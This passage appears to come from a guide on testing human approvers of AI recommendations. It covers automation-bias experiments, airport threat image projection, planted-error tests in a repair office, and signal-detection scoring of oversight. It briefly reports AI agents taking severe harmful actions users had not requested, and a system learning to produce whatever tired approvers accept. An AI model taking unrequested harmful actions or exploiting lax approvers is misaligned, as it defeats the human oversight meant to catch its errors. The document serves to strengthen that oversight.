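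Some researchers have gone further and given people reasons to trust the system. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The test is harsh but realistic, because a product has usually had a run of good results before an approver sees it.

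General warnings about AI don't seem to be enough to stop people from following wrong recommendations. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested 44 physicians who, according to NEJM Clinician, had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. They were randomly assigned to receive either error-free suggestions or suggestions containing deliberate, clinically significant errors. Those given the errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

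About 70% of the physicians in that trial consulted ChatGPT. Because the comparison between the two groups includes physicians who never saw a suggestion, it probably understates the harm to those who did. The trial scored reasoning rather than counting errors caught, so its result can't be compared with catch rates.

None of these experiments compared warned participants with unwarned ones, so they don't show how much a warning about planted errors helps. A general warning is the reasonable course for the example office, as with random marks. If approvers catch 35% of planted errors while half expecting a test, they would probably catch no more without the warning.

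### Why catch rates differ so much

Side by side, the experiments give catch rates from 13% to 76%.

| Experiment | Approvers | Wrong recommendations | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, plans that participants couldn't edit | Online participants | 3 of 6 | About 13% (said they distrusted the plan) |
| Anthropic | Paid software testers | One per session | 14% |
| Mammograms | Radiologists | 12 of 50 | 20% to 46% (gave the right rating) |
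| Hossain and colleagues, short description | Volunteers | 6 of 12 | 45% |
| Schlicker and colleagues, last block | Physicians and final-year students | 10 of 10 | 58% |
| Yan, approval of every action | People outside the software industry | 7 of 18 | 60% |
| Hossain and colleagues, consequence stated | Volunteers | 6 of 12 | 76% |

The rows in the table differ in too many ways to isolate a single cause. Visibility has the best support, because Hossain and colleagues changed only the screen. But it doesn't explain every result, since 86% of the testers in the Anthropic trial approved a dangerous command that they could have read.

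Repetition is a likely reason. The testers saw their one dangerous command among dozens of harmless ones, whereas people in the experiments with higher catch rates saw an error every two or three decisions. But frequent errors don't guarantee alertness. In Yan's study, people helped by an AI filter saw ten requests, seven of them overreaching, and still approved slightly more of the overreaching ones than people who saw all 18 actions.

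Expertise made a large difference with the mammograms only when the AI's suggestion was wrong. In those cases, inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating 19.8% of the time, moderately experienced ones 24.8% and very experienced ones 45.5%. When the suggestion was right, all three groups scored between 79% and 83%, so a manager who looked only at ordinary cases would have thought the groups equally good.

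Even so, the most experienced radiologists lost more than a third of their accuracy to bad suggestions. In other experiments, expertise made no visible difference. Neither work experience nor self-rated skill changed the results in the heart-sound trial, and Wilson and colleagues found no sign that hiring experience protected people from biased recommendations. But the heart-sound trial was small, and no single case in the hiring study contained a flaw that an experienced person could have spotted. Expertise probably helps most when it lets someone see directly what is wrong, as a radiologist can with a mammogram.

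The effect of stakes is the hardest to judge, because in all these experiments a missed error hurt nobody. A developer protecting her own database might read more carefully than a paid tester, or she might have a deadline and read less. Anthropic has some evidence from real work. Among sessions its safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a severe harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. So real consequences did not make manual approval reliable. But users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

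### When people resist a wrong recommendation

In the datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled, however, people usually kept their own answer when given wrong advice. The clearest example from real work is an earlier study, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020). In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a computer tool gave staff a risk score for each report of possible child abuse or neglect, and the staff decided whether to investigate. During a period when a fault made some scores wrong, staff were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong.

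Nobody planted these errors, and the decisions affected real families, so the case avoids the main weaknesses of the laboratory experiments. It also suggests that the staff did so well because they had correct information where the tool's was wrong, so they didn't need to reason better than it did. The fault lay in how the tool calculated a family's previous history with child welfare services. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* explains in its summary of the study that the staff could see the correct history in their own data systems and take it into account.

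The testers in the Anthropic trial could also have spotted the danger, but only by reading each prompt with fresh attention, whereas the child welfare staff looked at a family's records as part of their ordinary work. The staff were also reading a number, while today's language models produce a fluent argument for whatever they recommend, which may be harder to set aside. The child welfare fault predates such models, so it doesn't prove that approvers would resist a faulty recommendation now.

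Any office whose AI has had a known fault can repeat this kind of study. Suppose the example office learns that its AI used out-of-date roofing prices for two months. The assessor can work out which plans the AI would have recommended with the right prices, and check whether approvers refused the affected recommendations more often than similar ones from the months before. This doesn't require deceiving approvers, but the assessor can't choose the fault and may wait years for one that matters.

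The office can also test whether approvers miss errors because they lack independent information. For a random half of the planted errors, the approval screen could show the building's repair history from a source that the AI doesn't control. If approvers catch 11 of 20 errors with the history and 3 of 20 without it, independent information would probably help them more than another reminder to be careful.

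## Running planted-error tests during real work

A catch rate goes out of date when the AI, the approvers or the workload changes, so an office that relies on its approvers has to keep testing them. Airports have the same problem with the officers who check X-ray images of baggage. Many test them continuously during ordinary shifts, and researchers have studied the results for more than 20 years.

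### How airports test baggage screeners

Threat image projection is software that occasionally adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. The officer checking the image, called a screener, presses a button if something looks suspicious. If the threat was projected, a message appears at once and the screener checks the bag again without the added image. If the screener misses a projected threat, a different message appears. The share of projected threats that a screener finds is the hit rate, which corresponds to an approver's catch rate. In *One year later*, Schwaninger and Wales trace this kind of testing to proposals for radar monitors and factory inspectors that were already familiar in 1964.

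The best evidence on how well this works comes from *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues. They analysed about 1.2 million projected threats that 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years. Airports usually project threats onto 1% to 4% of bags, and this one did so on 2.9%. The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items past the checkpoint. Screeners whose hit rate on projected threats was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of finding the real item.

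Screeners' scores on projected threats are therefore some evidence of how well they detect real objects, but the scores overstate their performance. Screeners found 79% of the items in the covert tests, a lower rate than for projected threats.

One reason may be that some projected threats look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 projected images from their own airport. About a third of such images had a visible fault or showed an implausible scene. A bomb might appear to pass through the heel of a shoe, or a gun might lie on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would hide it.

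The faults seem to raise scores only slightly. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025), the same researchers estimated that the airport's miss rate would rise from 11.7% to 12.8% if no projected item lay at an odd angle to the rest of the bag. That estimate doesn't cover implausible hiding places, which may make projected items even easier to spot.

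How well scores distinguish between screeners also depends on which threats are in the image library. *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) compared two libraries. With a standard library for cabin baggage, 333 screeners found nearly every threat, so their scores barely differed. Even after seven months, their individual hit rates on odd and even days correlated only weakly (0.33). The checked-baggage library used 64 bombs chosen by police experts, each shown in eight bags of graded difficulty. For the 74 screeners tested with it, the correlation was 0.70 after one month. The checked-baggage system also showed complete stored images instead of adding threats to images of passing bags, so difficulty may not explain the whole improvement.

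A library of planted errors can also become less useful as people come to recognise its contents. Buser and colleagues found that hit rates at the airport they studied rose over the four years, but they couldn't tell whether the screeners had improved or had come to recognise the images.

### Planting flaws in live plans

The example office can borrow most of this procedure. The assessor starts with past repairs that went wrong, such as one that closed a school during exams or one whose budget left out the scaffolding. When a suitable new job comes up, the assessor puts the same mistake into the recommended plan and leaves the rest of the AI's text alone, because approvers might recognise a plan written from scratch as a test. To check whether the planted flaws are recognisable, the assessor can show a colleague ten of them mixed with ten natural flaws and ask which are which. If the colleague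 gets far more than half right, approvers can probably recognise a test too.

The two engineers who confirm that the flaw makes the plan unacceptable should also check that someone could find the flaw from the approval screen and its linked documents. Airport security has a similar outside check. According to QinetiQ's *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)*, the company reviews new threat-image libraries for Britain's aviation regulator and transport department. The office should use each flawed plan only once, because the three approvers will talk to each other about it.

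A computer decides at random whether each job gets a planted flaw. With a 5% chance per job, the office will plant about 60 a year, though the number could easily be 45 or 75. Planting exactly one a week would give a steadier number, but an approver who knew that week's test had passed could check less carefully until the next week.

The flaw should exist only on the approval screen. A gun projected onto an X-ray image can't hurt anyone because it isn't in the bag. Similarly, the system stores the AI's original menu separately while the approver decides. Whether she accepts or refuses the flawed plan, the system then tells her it was a test and gives her the original menu for a real decision, much as a screener checks the bag again. It has to tell her immediately because she may phone the contractor as soon as she has signed.

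Blocks can fail. If approvers accept 39 of 60 planted plans and the block works 99% of the time, the office has about a one in three chance of letting at least one flawed plan through during the year:

1 − 0.99³⁹ = 32%

A second block that works just as well and fails independently would reduce this to about 0.4%. A planted flaw that could injure someone should not go into live work without both blocks. Urgent jobs should be exempt from the tests, because even a ten-minute delay could matter to people with water coming through the ceiling.

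When the assessor reveals the test, the approver should learn what the flaw was and where she could have found it. She should also learn that the assessor planted it. Otherwise she would think the AI is wrong about twice as often as it really is, and might start refusing sound plans.

The assessor logs every planted flaw, including the past failure it came from, who saw it, what they decided and why, and whether the block worked. The office can also use the log to keep tests out of its other figures. If it counted the 60 planted cases as ordinary decisions, its acceptance rate would fall from 94% to 92.6%, and the approvers would seem to have become stricter. Planted cases must also stay out of the AI's training data. Mitchell and colleagues warn that a system trained on people's approvals can learn to produce whatever tired people approve, and 39 approvals of deliberately bad plans would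 train it to produce more of them.

### How many planted errors are enough

A perfect score on a short test proves less than it seems to. If an approver misses flaws at a rate m, her chance of catching all of n planted flaws is (1 − m)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that is still reasonably consistent with a perfect score is the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

highest plausible miss rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

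This gives about 14% for 20 planted flaws and about 5% for 60. Dividing 3 by the number of flaws gives nearly the same answer. An approver who catches all 20 could therefore still be missing one flaw in seven.

The same formula works for an approver who catches nothing. If she misses all 20, her true catch rate is probably below 14%.

Results between these extremes are less precise. The office planted 40 flaws in its first year, and its approvers caught 14. If it plants 60 in the second year and they catch 21, the catch rate is again 35%, and the 95% confidence interval narrows only from 22–50% to 24–48%. Estimating the rate to within five percentage points would take about 350 planted flaws, or more than one for every four real decisions.

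Each of the three approvers sees about 20 of the 60 planted errors. An approver who catches seven of 20 has an estimated catch rate of 35%, with a 95% confidence interval of 18% to 57%.

Comparing individual airport screeners reliably takes many tests. Reliability is the share of the variation in people's scores that reflects real differences between them. Buser and colleagues found that it took about 100 projected threats per screener to reach a reliability of 0.7, which is enough to sort screeners roughly into groups. The number needed rose to 189 as hit rates approached the maximum and the screeners' scores converged. For decisions with consequences for an individual, such as compulsory retraining, they recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, which took between 159 and 324 threats.

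They also confirmed that a standard formula predicts how reliability changes with the length of a test. If a test has reliability r₁, one that is k times as long has

r₂ = k·r₁ / (1 + (k − 1)·r₁)

Twenty planted flaws are a fifth of 100, so k is 0.2 and the reliability is 0.14/0.44, or about 0.32. If the airport figures applied to the office, about two thirds of the variation in its approvers' scores would be luck. The office's scores may be more reliable than this because approvers may differ from one another more than trained screeners do, but they may be less reliable if flawed plans vary more in difficulty than X-ray images. To give each approver 100 tests, the office would have to run the tests for five years or plant flaws in a quarter of the 400 decisions each approver makes in a year.

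### Why frequent planting flatters the result

Planting that many flaws would cause a different problem, because people find things more easily when they are common. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that in an artificial baggage search Wolfe and colleagues published in 2005, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect, and it worries them because many important searches are for rare things. For example, screening finds only three or four breast cancers per 1,000 women in North America, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

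The effect is hard to remove. Wolfe's group later tried seven remedies, including forcing people to respond more slowly and having them search in pairs. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that the only one that worked was inserting bursts of trials with frequent targets and feedback. The bursts also caused more false alarms.

Planted targets can have a similar effect when scattered through the work. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched for rare letters among similar ones. In one experiment with 81 students, adding 50 planted targets to 150 ordinary trials raised detection of the ordinary targets from 68.7% to 74.4%, and false alarms stayed rare. The improvement didn't depend on telling people whether they had found the planted target. Becker and colleagues concluded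 that planting works mainly by making the target seem more common.

But people improved only at finding what the researchers planted. When students searched for both T and O but every planted target was the same letter, they got no better at finding the other one. An office that plants only missing scaffolding costs may make its approvers excellent at checking scaffolding but no better at noticing a weak beam. Its catch rate would then look good even though approvers were no more likely to catch errors that make the building unsafe.

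Planting errors can also make people more willing to object without improving their judgment. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) compared two ways of reading simulated scans. In one, a single person read each scan, and enough targets were planted that 44% of all images contained one. In the other, which is the Australian practice, two people read each scan. In the more realistic experiment, the planted targets increased both hits and false alarms, and people distinguished scans with targets from scans without them about equally well under both schemes. Each experiment had only 34 participants, and the schemes also differed in how a second person reviewed the results, so planting may not be the only cause.

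In all these experiments, people looked for an object in a picture, which is a different task from reading a repair plan. Even so, an approver who has just learned that she signed a bad plan will probably read the next one more carefully. With 60 planted flaws a year, the share of flawed recommendations that the office's approvers see rises from about 5% to nearly 10%.

If the office keeps planting flaws at the same rate, the extra vigilance becomes part of its normal work, and 35% is a fair estimate of the catch rate for the kinds of flaw it plants. If it stops after a year but still quotes the 35%, it will probably overstate the share of flaws its approvers catch. The office could test for the extra vigilance by planting 20 flaws in one half of the year and 40 in the other. However, the two catch rates would have to differ by about 26 percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation,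 so one small office can't settle the question.

### Habituation testing for agents in finance

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft, proposes that financial firms run such tests on the people who approve AI agents' actions. In this "habituation testing," the firm periodically inserts proposals that are harmless but materially wrong, intercepts them before they take effect, and measures how many the reviewers catch. For instance, a lending agent might propose recording a borrower's income as $84,000 when the payslip shows $48,000. Hsu, the lead author, is a former acting head of the agency that supervises national banks in the United States.

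It differs from airport testing in what happens after a bad result. Hsu and colleagues sort agents into tiers of autonomy. In one tier, a person approves every material action, and in the next, the agent handles the whole task and asks for help when it is unsure. If the evidence shows that people approve by reflex, the firm has to classify the agent in the more autonomous tier, whatever its settings. A low catch rate is therefore treated first as evidence that the firm has misdescribed its own system, and the firm can no longer claim human approval as a safeguard.

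The draft doesn't specify how low a catch rate has to be for this to happen, and it calls for field trials to set such thresholds. It also leaves open whether these tests predict how reviewers will respond to unusual cases in real work. The airport results are encouraging, because scores on projected threats predicted the results of covert tests. But screeners always look for much the same things, while a reviewer in a bank may face a kind of error that nobody thought to plant.

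### What to tell approvers and how to use their scores

As with random marks, approvers should know in advance that some jobs will include tests, but not which ones. They should also know why the office is planting flawed plans and who will see the results. The screeners in Buser and colleagues' study knew that the software was monitoring them but still missed some threats. Chen and Howe told their participants about the planted targets because a clinic could not deceive its radiologists.

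Consent is harder to obtain, because an employee who fears for her job if she refuses has not agreed freely. Letting people opt out would be fairer, but the least careful approvers might opt out first, and the catch rate would then measure only those who stayed. A reasonable compromise is to negotiate the rules with staff representatives in advance and put in writing what managers may do with the results.

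The hardest of those rules concerns discipline. Under European Union rules, a screener whose hit rate falls below a set minimum must retrain and pass a test before returning to the X-ray machine. Some airports also reward or penalise screeners for their scores. A busy airport can at least collect enough data to judge screeners with some fairness. Those in the study by Buser and colleagues saw an average of 345 projected threats every six months.

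The office has only 20 results a year for each approver. Someone with a true catch rate of 35% has about a 12% chance of catching four or fewer and about the same chance of catching ten or more. A manager could easily reprimand one approver and promote another because of luck alone.

Punishing people for misses would also distort the results. An approver who fears a reprimand can catch more planted flaws by refusing more plans, including sound ones, just as a baggage screener can raise her hit rate by stopping more bags. Hofer and Schwaninger found that some cabin-baggage screeners never raised an alarm when there was no projected threat, while one did so 19% of the time. This is one reason to score catches together with false refusals. Mitchell and colleagues, who call planted errors "canaries", cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being useful once it becomes a target. They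 also point out that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that managers may later use the data to judge performance.

They suggest gentler responses to a missed error, such as a break, a change of task or more training. The office would be safest giving each approver her own results and managers only the overall rate, which is also more precise than any individual's. It should make an exception for an approver who catches none of 20 planted errors, because it can't ignore evidence that she would approve almost anything. A second person should review her structural plans straight away, and the office should then find out whether she has enough time, information and training before deciding she is the problem.

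## Scoring approvers against plan quality and results

An approver could catch every planted error by refusing every plan, so the assessor needs a false-refusal rate as well as a catch rate. To estimate it, the assessor can ask outside engineers to compare the recommended plan with the approver's choice wherever the two differ, without telling them which is which. The example office would have 72 such comparisons a year. Suppose the engineers find that approvers replaced a flawed plan with a sound one in 21 cases, a sound plan with a worse one in 46, and one sound plan with another in five. The AI recommends about 1,140 sound plans a year, so the false-refusal rate is 46/1,140, or 4%. The approvers also caught 21 of the roughly 60 flawed recommendations, or 35%, which matches their catch rate for planted errors.

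These approvers pick out flawed plans better than chance, even though they make more than twice as many wrong refusals as right ones. The AI recommends 19 sound plans for every flawed one, so someone refusing at random would make 19 wrong refusals for every right one.

### Separating judgment from readiness to refuse

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose scoring human overseers with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study judgments based on uncertain evidence, such as whether a scan shows a tumour. Applied to approvers, the theory separates how well they detect flawed plans (discrimination) from how readily they refuse a plan (the refusal threshold).

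The model assumes that every plan gives the approver an impression of how suspicious it is. Impressions of sound plans vary along a bell curve, and so do impressions of flawed plans, but flawed plans look more suspicious on average. The approver refuses any plan that looks more suspicious than her threshold. Discrimination, which psychologists write as d′, is the distance between the averages of the two curves in standard deviations. With a catch rate c and a false-refusal rate f,

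d′ = z(c) − z(f)

refusal threshold = −(z(c) + z(f)) / 2

Here z turns a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the average. Half the area under the curve lies below the average, so z(50%) is 0. Likewise, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. The spreadsheet function NORM.S.INV calculates z.

For the office, z(35%) is −0.385 and z(4%) is −1.751, so d′ is 1.37 and the threshold is 1.07. A threshold of zero would mean the approvers miss flawed plans as often as they wrongly refuse sound ones. A positive threshold means they lean towards approving.

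| Approver | Catch rate | False-refusal rate | Discrimination (d′) | Refusal threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses 6% of plans at random | 6% | 6% | 0 | 1.55 |
| The office's approvers | 35% | 4% | 1.37 | 1.07 |
| Equally perceptive but quicker to refuse | 58.4% | 12.4% | 1.37 | 0.47 |
| Refuses most plans | 90% | 80% | 0.44 | −1.06 |

The last approver has by far the highest catch rate, but she can barely tell flawed plans from sound ones. Subtracting the false-refusal rate from the catch rate doesn't solve the problem, because it gives the office's approvers 31 points and the quicker refuser 46, although they are equally perceptive.

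The formula breaks down when an approver catches all of the planted errors or none of them, because z is then infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) recommends a standard correction, which adds 0.5 to the number of catches and 1 to the number of planted errors, and likewise adds 0.5 to the number of false refusals and 1 to the number of sound plans. An approver who catches none of 20 planted errors has a corrected catch rate of 0.5/21, or 2.4%. If she also wrongly refuses 15 of 380 sound plans, her d′ is −0.24, which is no better than random refusal.

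Scores for individuals are imprecise. Over two years, the office's approvers together caught 35 of 100 planted errors, which puts their d′ between about 1.1 and 1.6. For one approver who catches seven of 20, the range is about 0.8 to 2.0. Combining approvers narrows the range, but if one is strict and another is lenient, their combined rates make the pair look less perceptive than either is alone.

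Measuring discrimination helps interpret some of the planted-error experiments. When Hossain and colleagues added facts to an approval screen and stated the consequence of the request, the catch rate rose from 45% to 76%, but false refusals also rose, from 8% to 14%. Those rates give a d′ of about 1.26 for the screen with the least information and 1.77 for the one with the most. The reviewers became more willing to refuse, but they also got better at telling which requests were unsafe.

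### More persuasive advice, much the same judgment

Other displays change how often people accept advice but have little effect on their judgment. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether the prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. Three car experts had already decided the right answers. Each participant saw 16 listings with advice from GPT-5.1, and the researchers picked the listings so that the advice was right 75% of the time.

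One group saw only the AI's overall verdict. Other groups also saw an explanation, separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the car's specifications, or both. The group that saw everything accepted more of the right advice than the group that saw only the overall verdict (77.4% compared with 67.8%), but overrode less of the wrong advice (35.4% compared with 43.8%).

These rates give a d′ of about 0.31 for the plainest display and 0.38 for the richest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The refusal threshold rose from 0.31 to 0.56, so people accepted more advice without becoming noticeably better at judging it. This was partly because people found it persuasive when the photographs and the specifications supported the same verdict. The researchers had chosen listings for which this agreement was unrelated to whether the AI was right.

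The richest display's apparent success depended on how often the AI was right. Correct decisions rose from 61.8% to 66.9%, but accepting more advice was bound to help when three quarters of it was right. If the AI had been right only half the time, the same acceptance and override rates would have raised accuracy only from 55.8% to 56.4%. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) makes the general point that accuracy and agreement scores can hide a shift in how much evidence people demand.

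All four groups also did worse than the AI alone, which was right 75% of the time. Instead of rubber-stamping its answers, participants overrode it in 30.5% of their decisions, and more than two thirds of those overrides replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

The people in the datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled were similar, adopting 34% of the right advice that contradicted them and 20% of the wrong advice, which gives a d′ of about 0.43. Berger and colleagues count accepting advice as the response, whereas the formulas above count refusing it. The difference leaves d′ unchanged but reverses the sign of the threshold, so an assessor should check which convention a study uses before comparing thresholds.

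An assessor can't tell from a low d′ what to fix. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) suggests asking whether the person had the right information, whether they noticed it, and whether they understood what it meant. An approver who misses a weak beam may have had no drawing on her screen, skipped the drawing, or looked at it without knowing what load the beam had to carry. She needs a screen that shows the drawing in the first case, more time in the second, and an engineer's help in the third.

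### Too much reliance, or reliance in the wrong cases

An approver may follow the AI too often or too rarely. She may also follow it about as often as she should, but in the wrong cases. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues) separates the losses from these two kinds of error by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information.

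Their method needs the approver's unaided choice as well as the recommendation, and it uses four scores:

- The baseline is the better of two fixed policies, always taking the recommendation and always keeping the unaided choice.
- The benchmark is the best score anyone could get by choosing between the two case by case.
- The constrained benchmark is the best score for someone who takes the recommendation exactly as often as the approver did, but in the best possible cases.
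- The actual score is what the approver achieved.

reliance loss = (benchmark − constrained benchmark) / (benchmark − baseline)

discrimination loss = (constrained benchmark − actual score) / (benchmark − baseline)

The office can apply this to the 80 cases in which its approvers' unaided choice differed from the recommendation. Always taking the recommendation would have given 72 sound plans, and always keeping the unaided choice would have given 17, so the baseline is 72. The benchmark is 77, the number of cases in which at least one of the two plans was sound. The approvers chose a sound plan in 64 cases.

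The approvers had switched to the recommended plan in 64 of the 80 cases. Someone switching exactly that often could still have got all 77 sound plans, by switching in the 60 cases where it helped and in four where it made no difference. The constrained benchmark is therefore also 77, and the reliance loss is zero. The discrimination loss is (77 − 64)/(77 − 72), or 2.6, so the approvers lost more than twice what a perfect combination could have added to the AI's choices. Telling them to trust the AI more or less would not address the problem, because they need help seeing which recommendations are wrong.

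This result is worse than a d′ of 1.37 suggests because it covers only disagreements, while the d′ covers all recommendations, including the many that the approvers would have chosen anyway.

The benchmark of 77 relies on hindsight. Approvers may have had no way to tell from the approval screen which recommendations were flawed, in which case the best possible score would be 72, the same as always following the AI. Guo and colleagues treat the hindsight score as an upper limit, and get a lower one by grouping similar cases and choosing the best policy for each group. Engineers with plenty of time found 90% of the office's planted flaws, so most of them were visible to someone who looked hard enough.

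Guo and colleagues reanalysed three published experiments. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake, with help from an AI that was far better at the task. Even a perfect combination of the two would barely have beaten the AI alone, so the experiment could hardly have shown people adding anything. In another, people answered questions from an American law school admission test, and with the AI's help they did better than either people or the AI alone. Explanations brought no further improvement, and the original researchers suspected that people were relying on the AI too much. The reanalysis confirmed this, but found that over-reliance reduced their performance very little. Most of their shortfall came from misjudging which questions to accept the AI's answer on.

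### Does the approver improve on the AI's pick?

Even a perceptive approver can make an office's results worse if the AI is good enough. The European Union's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) considers human oversight effective only when it has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes. To check this, an assessor needs to compare the results of the approver's choices with what would have happened without her.

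Four policies make useful comparisons. The figures for the unaided approvers come from the 200 cases in which they chose before seeing the recommendation. For these figures, we assume the engineers found two flawed plans among the 120 cases where the approver and the AI agreed. For the random draw, we assume half the plans on the office's menus are sound.

| Who picks the plan | Sound plans in a year of 1,200 decisions |
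|---|---|
| The AI alone | 1,140 |
| The approver, after seeing the recommendation | about 1,115 |
| The approver, unaided | about 810 |
| A random draw from the menu | about 600 |

Even without help, the approvers beat the random draw, so they know something about repairs. With the AI's help, they gain about 305 sound plans a year. But the office would have had 25 more sound plans if it had removed the approvers and carried out whatever the AI recommended. A manager who compared only the middle two rows would miss this shortfall and conclude that the partnership was a great success. The random draw shows whether the choice of plan matters, because it would do as well as any other method if every plan on the menu were equally good.

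These counts treat every mistake alike, but a flawed plan usually does more harm than a wrong refusal. Suppose that each flawed plan costs ten units and each wrong refusal costs one. The AI alone would cost 60 × 10 = 600 units a year. The approvers save

21 × 10 − 46 × 1 = 164 units

or a little over a quarter of the total. They break even when a flawed plan costs 46/21, or about 2.2, times as much as a wrong refusal. If the ratio is higher than that, the office is better off with them, even though it ends up with fewer sound plans.

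This result is uncertain because the confidence interval for the catch rate in the first year's test ran from about 22% to 50%, which puts the saving anywhere from about 86 to 254 units. The office also has to pay for the approvers' time. If a unit is worth €1,000, the saving is about €137 per decision, enough to pay for a careful reading but not for a day's site visit.

The cost of a wrong refusal matters even more, and it depends on what the approver chooses instead. In the two-step sample, approvers rejected nine sound recommendations in favour of their own choices, all of which the engineers had graded as flawed. If 19 or more of the 46 wrong refusals led to plans as bad as the AI's flawed ones, the approvers would cost the office more than they saved. The engineers should therefore estimate the cost of each replacement plan as well as judge whether it is worse.

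Once the office has settled on costs, it can work out how suspicious a plan should look before an approver refuses it. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives the formula, which for an approver becomes

best threshold = (share of sound plans / share of flawed plans) × (cost of a wrong refusal / cost of a missed flaw)

This threshold is a likelihood ratio, the probability of the approver's impression if the plan is flawed divided by its probability if the plan is sound. For the office, it is 19 × 1/10, or 1.9. This means an approver should refuse a plan when she thinks there is more than a one in 11 chance that it is flawed. McLaughlin and Spiess use the same kind of rule in their hiring example, where the cut-off depends only on how much worse one mistake is than the other.

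The office's approvers refuse only when the ratio reaches about 4.3, which corresponds to an 18% chance of a flaw. If they refused at 1.9 without getting any better at spotting flaws, they would catch 35 flawed plans instead of 21 and wrongly refuse about 141 sound ones instead of 46. The saving would rise from 164 to about 209 units. Refusals would rise from 67 to 176 a year, not counting swaps between equally good plans, and managers who judge approvers by how smoothly the work goes would probably object.

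That calculation assumes that the bell-curve model holds and that approvers can change their threshold when asked. Someone told to refuse more plans might just refuse the expensive ones, so the office would have to measure both rates again after the change.

### When people and AI decide together

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) bring together much of the experimental evidence on whether people add anything to AI. AI agents keep the meta-analysis up to date by finding papers and extracting their results. By October 2026 it covered 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on generative AI. People working with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. However, in the 171 comparisons that also tested AI alone, people working with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better.

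The same researchers' 2024 meta-analysis, mostly of older kinds of AI, found a gain of 0.64 over people alone and a loss of 0.23 against the better of people alone or AI alone. The two analyses share few studies, so their agreement is good evidence for the pattern.

The loss doesn't mean that a human check always makes things worse. Results varied greatly between experiments, and each combination was compared with whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. When the people are better, a combination can improve on the AI's pick and still fall short of the people alone. Choosing the better performer after each experiment also slightly favours that performer, because its score is partly luck. Most experiments score average performance, whereas an office may employ approvers mainly to stop a few ruinous plans.

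*Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that in the 2024 analysis, human-AI combinations tended to lose performance in decision tasks and gain it in tasks such as writing. They usually beat both partners when people were better than the AI, and fell short of the AI when it was better. These findings are less encouraging for approvers, since approving plans is a decision task and an organisation usually lets an AI recommend plans because the AI is good at it. *Confirmation bias* also notes that the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no clear effect, though the larger 2026 analysis again found a loss.

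There are exceptions besides the hiring experiment by McLaughlin and Spiess. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) reports that people working with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, did better than the model alone, which answered 71% of the questions correctly. They even improved on questions the model could not solve by itself. But those people were solving problems jointly with the AI, and an approver who receives three finished plans has fewer chances to contribute. *AutoAnalysis* found better results where people and AI divided the work, although that finding is exploratory.

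Berger and colleagues tested a different arrangement, in which a person and an AI judge each case separately, and a second person breaks the tie without advice if they disagree. In simulations based on the ten datasets, this beat always giving people the AI's advice by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. It needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, which would be expensive for the example office.

The tiebreaker arrangement is also a weaker safeguard against the AI's mistakes. When the AI was wrong, the arrangement produced the right answer about 12 percentage points less often than people advised by the AI. Tiebreakers sided against a wrong AI 47% of the time, compared with 80% for people who received its advice. The arrangement was more accurate on average because the AI was usually right. An office worried mainly about rare disasters could reasonably prefer to have the AI advise people,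 even though that method is less accurate overall.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

In most of these experiments, the researchers knew the right answer, but an office has to wait for a plan's results, and it gets them only for plans it carries out. If an approver refuses plan B for the school roof and chooses the patch, nobody will know how plan B would have gone. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the decisions determine which cases have a known result.

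Random assignment solves part of the problem. Suppose the office wants to know whether showing approvers a building's repair history improves their decisions. It shows the history for 600 randomly chosen jobs and hides it for the other 600, then records how the approved recommendations turn out.

| Recommended plan | History hidden | History shown |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, turned out well | 530 | 552 |
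| Approved, went wrong | 25 | 12 |
| Refused, result unknown | 45 | 36 |

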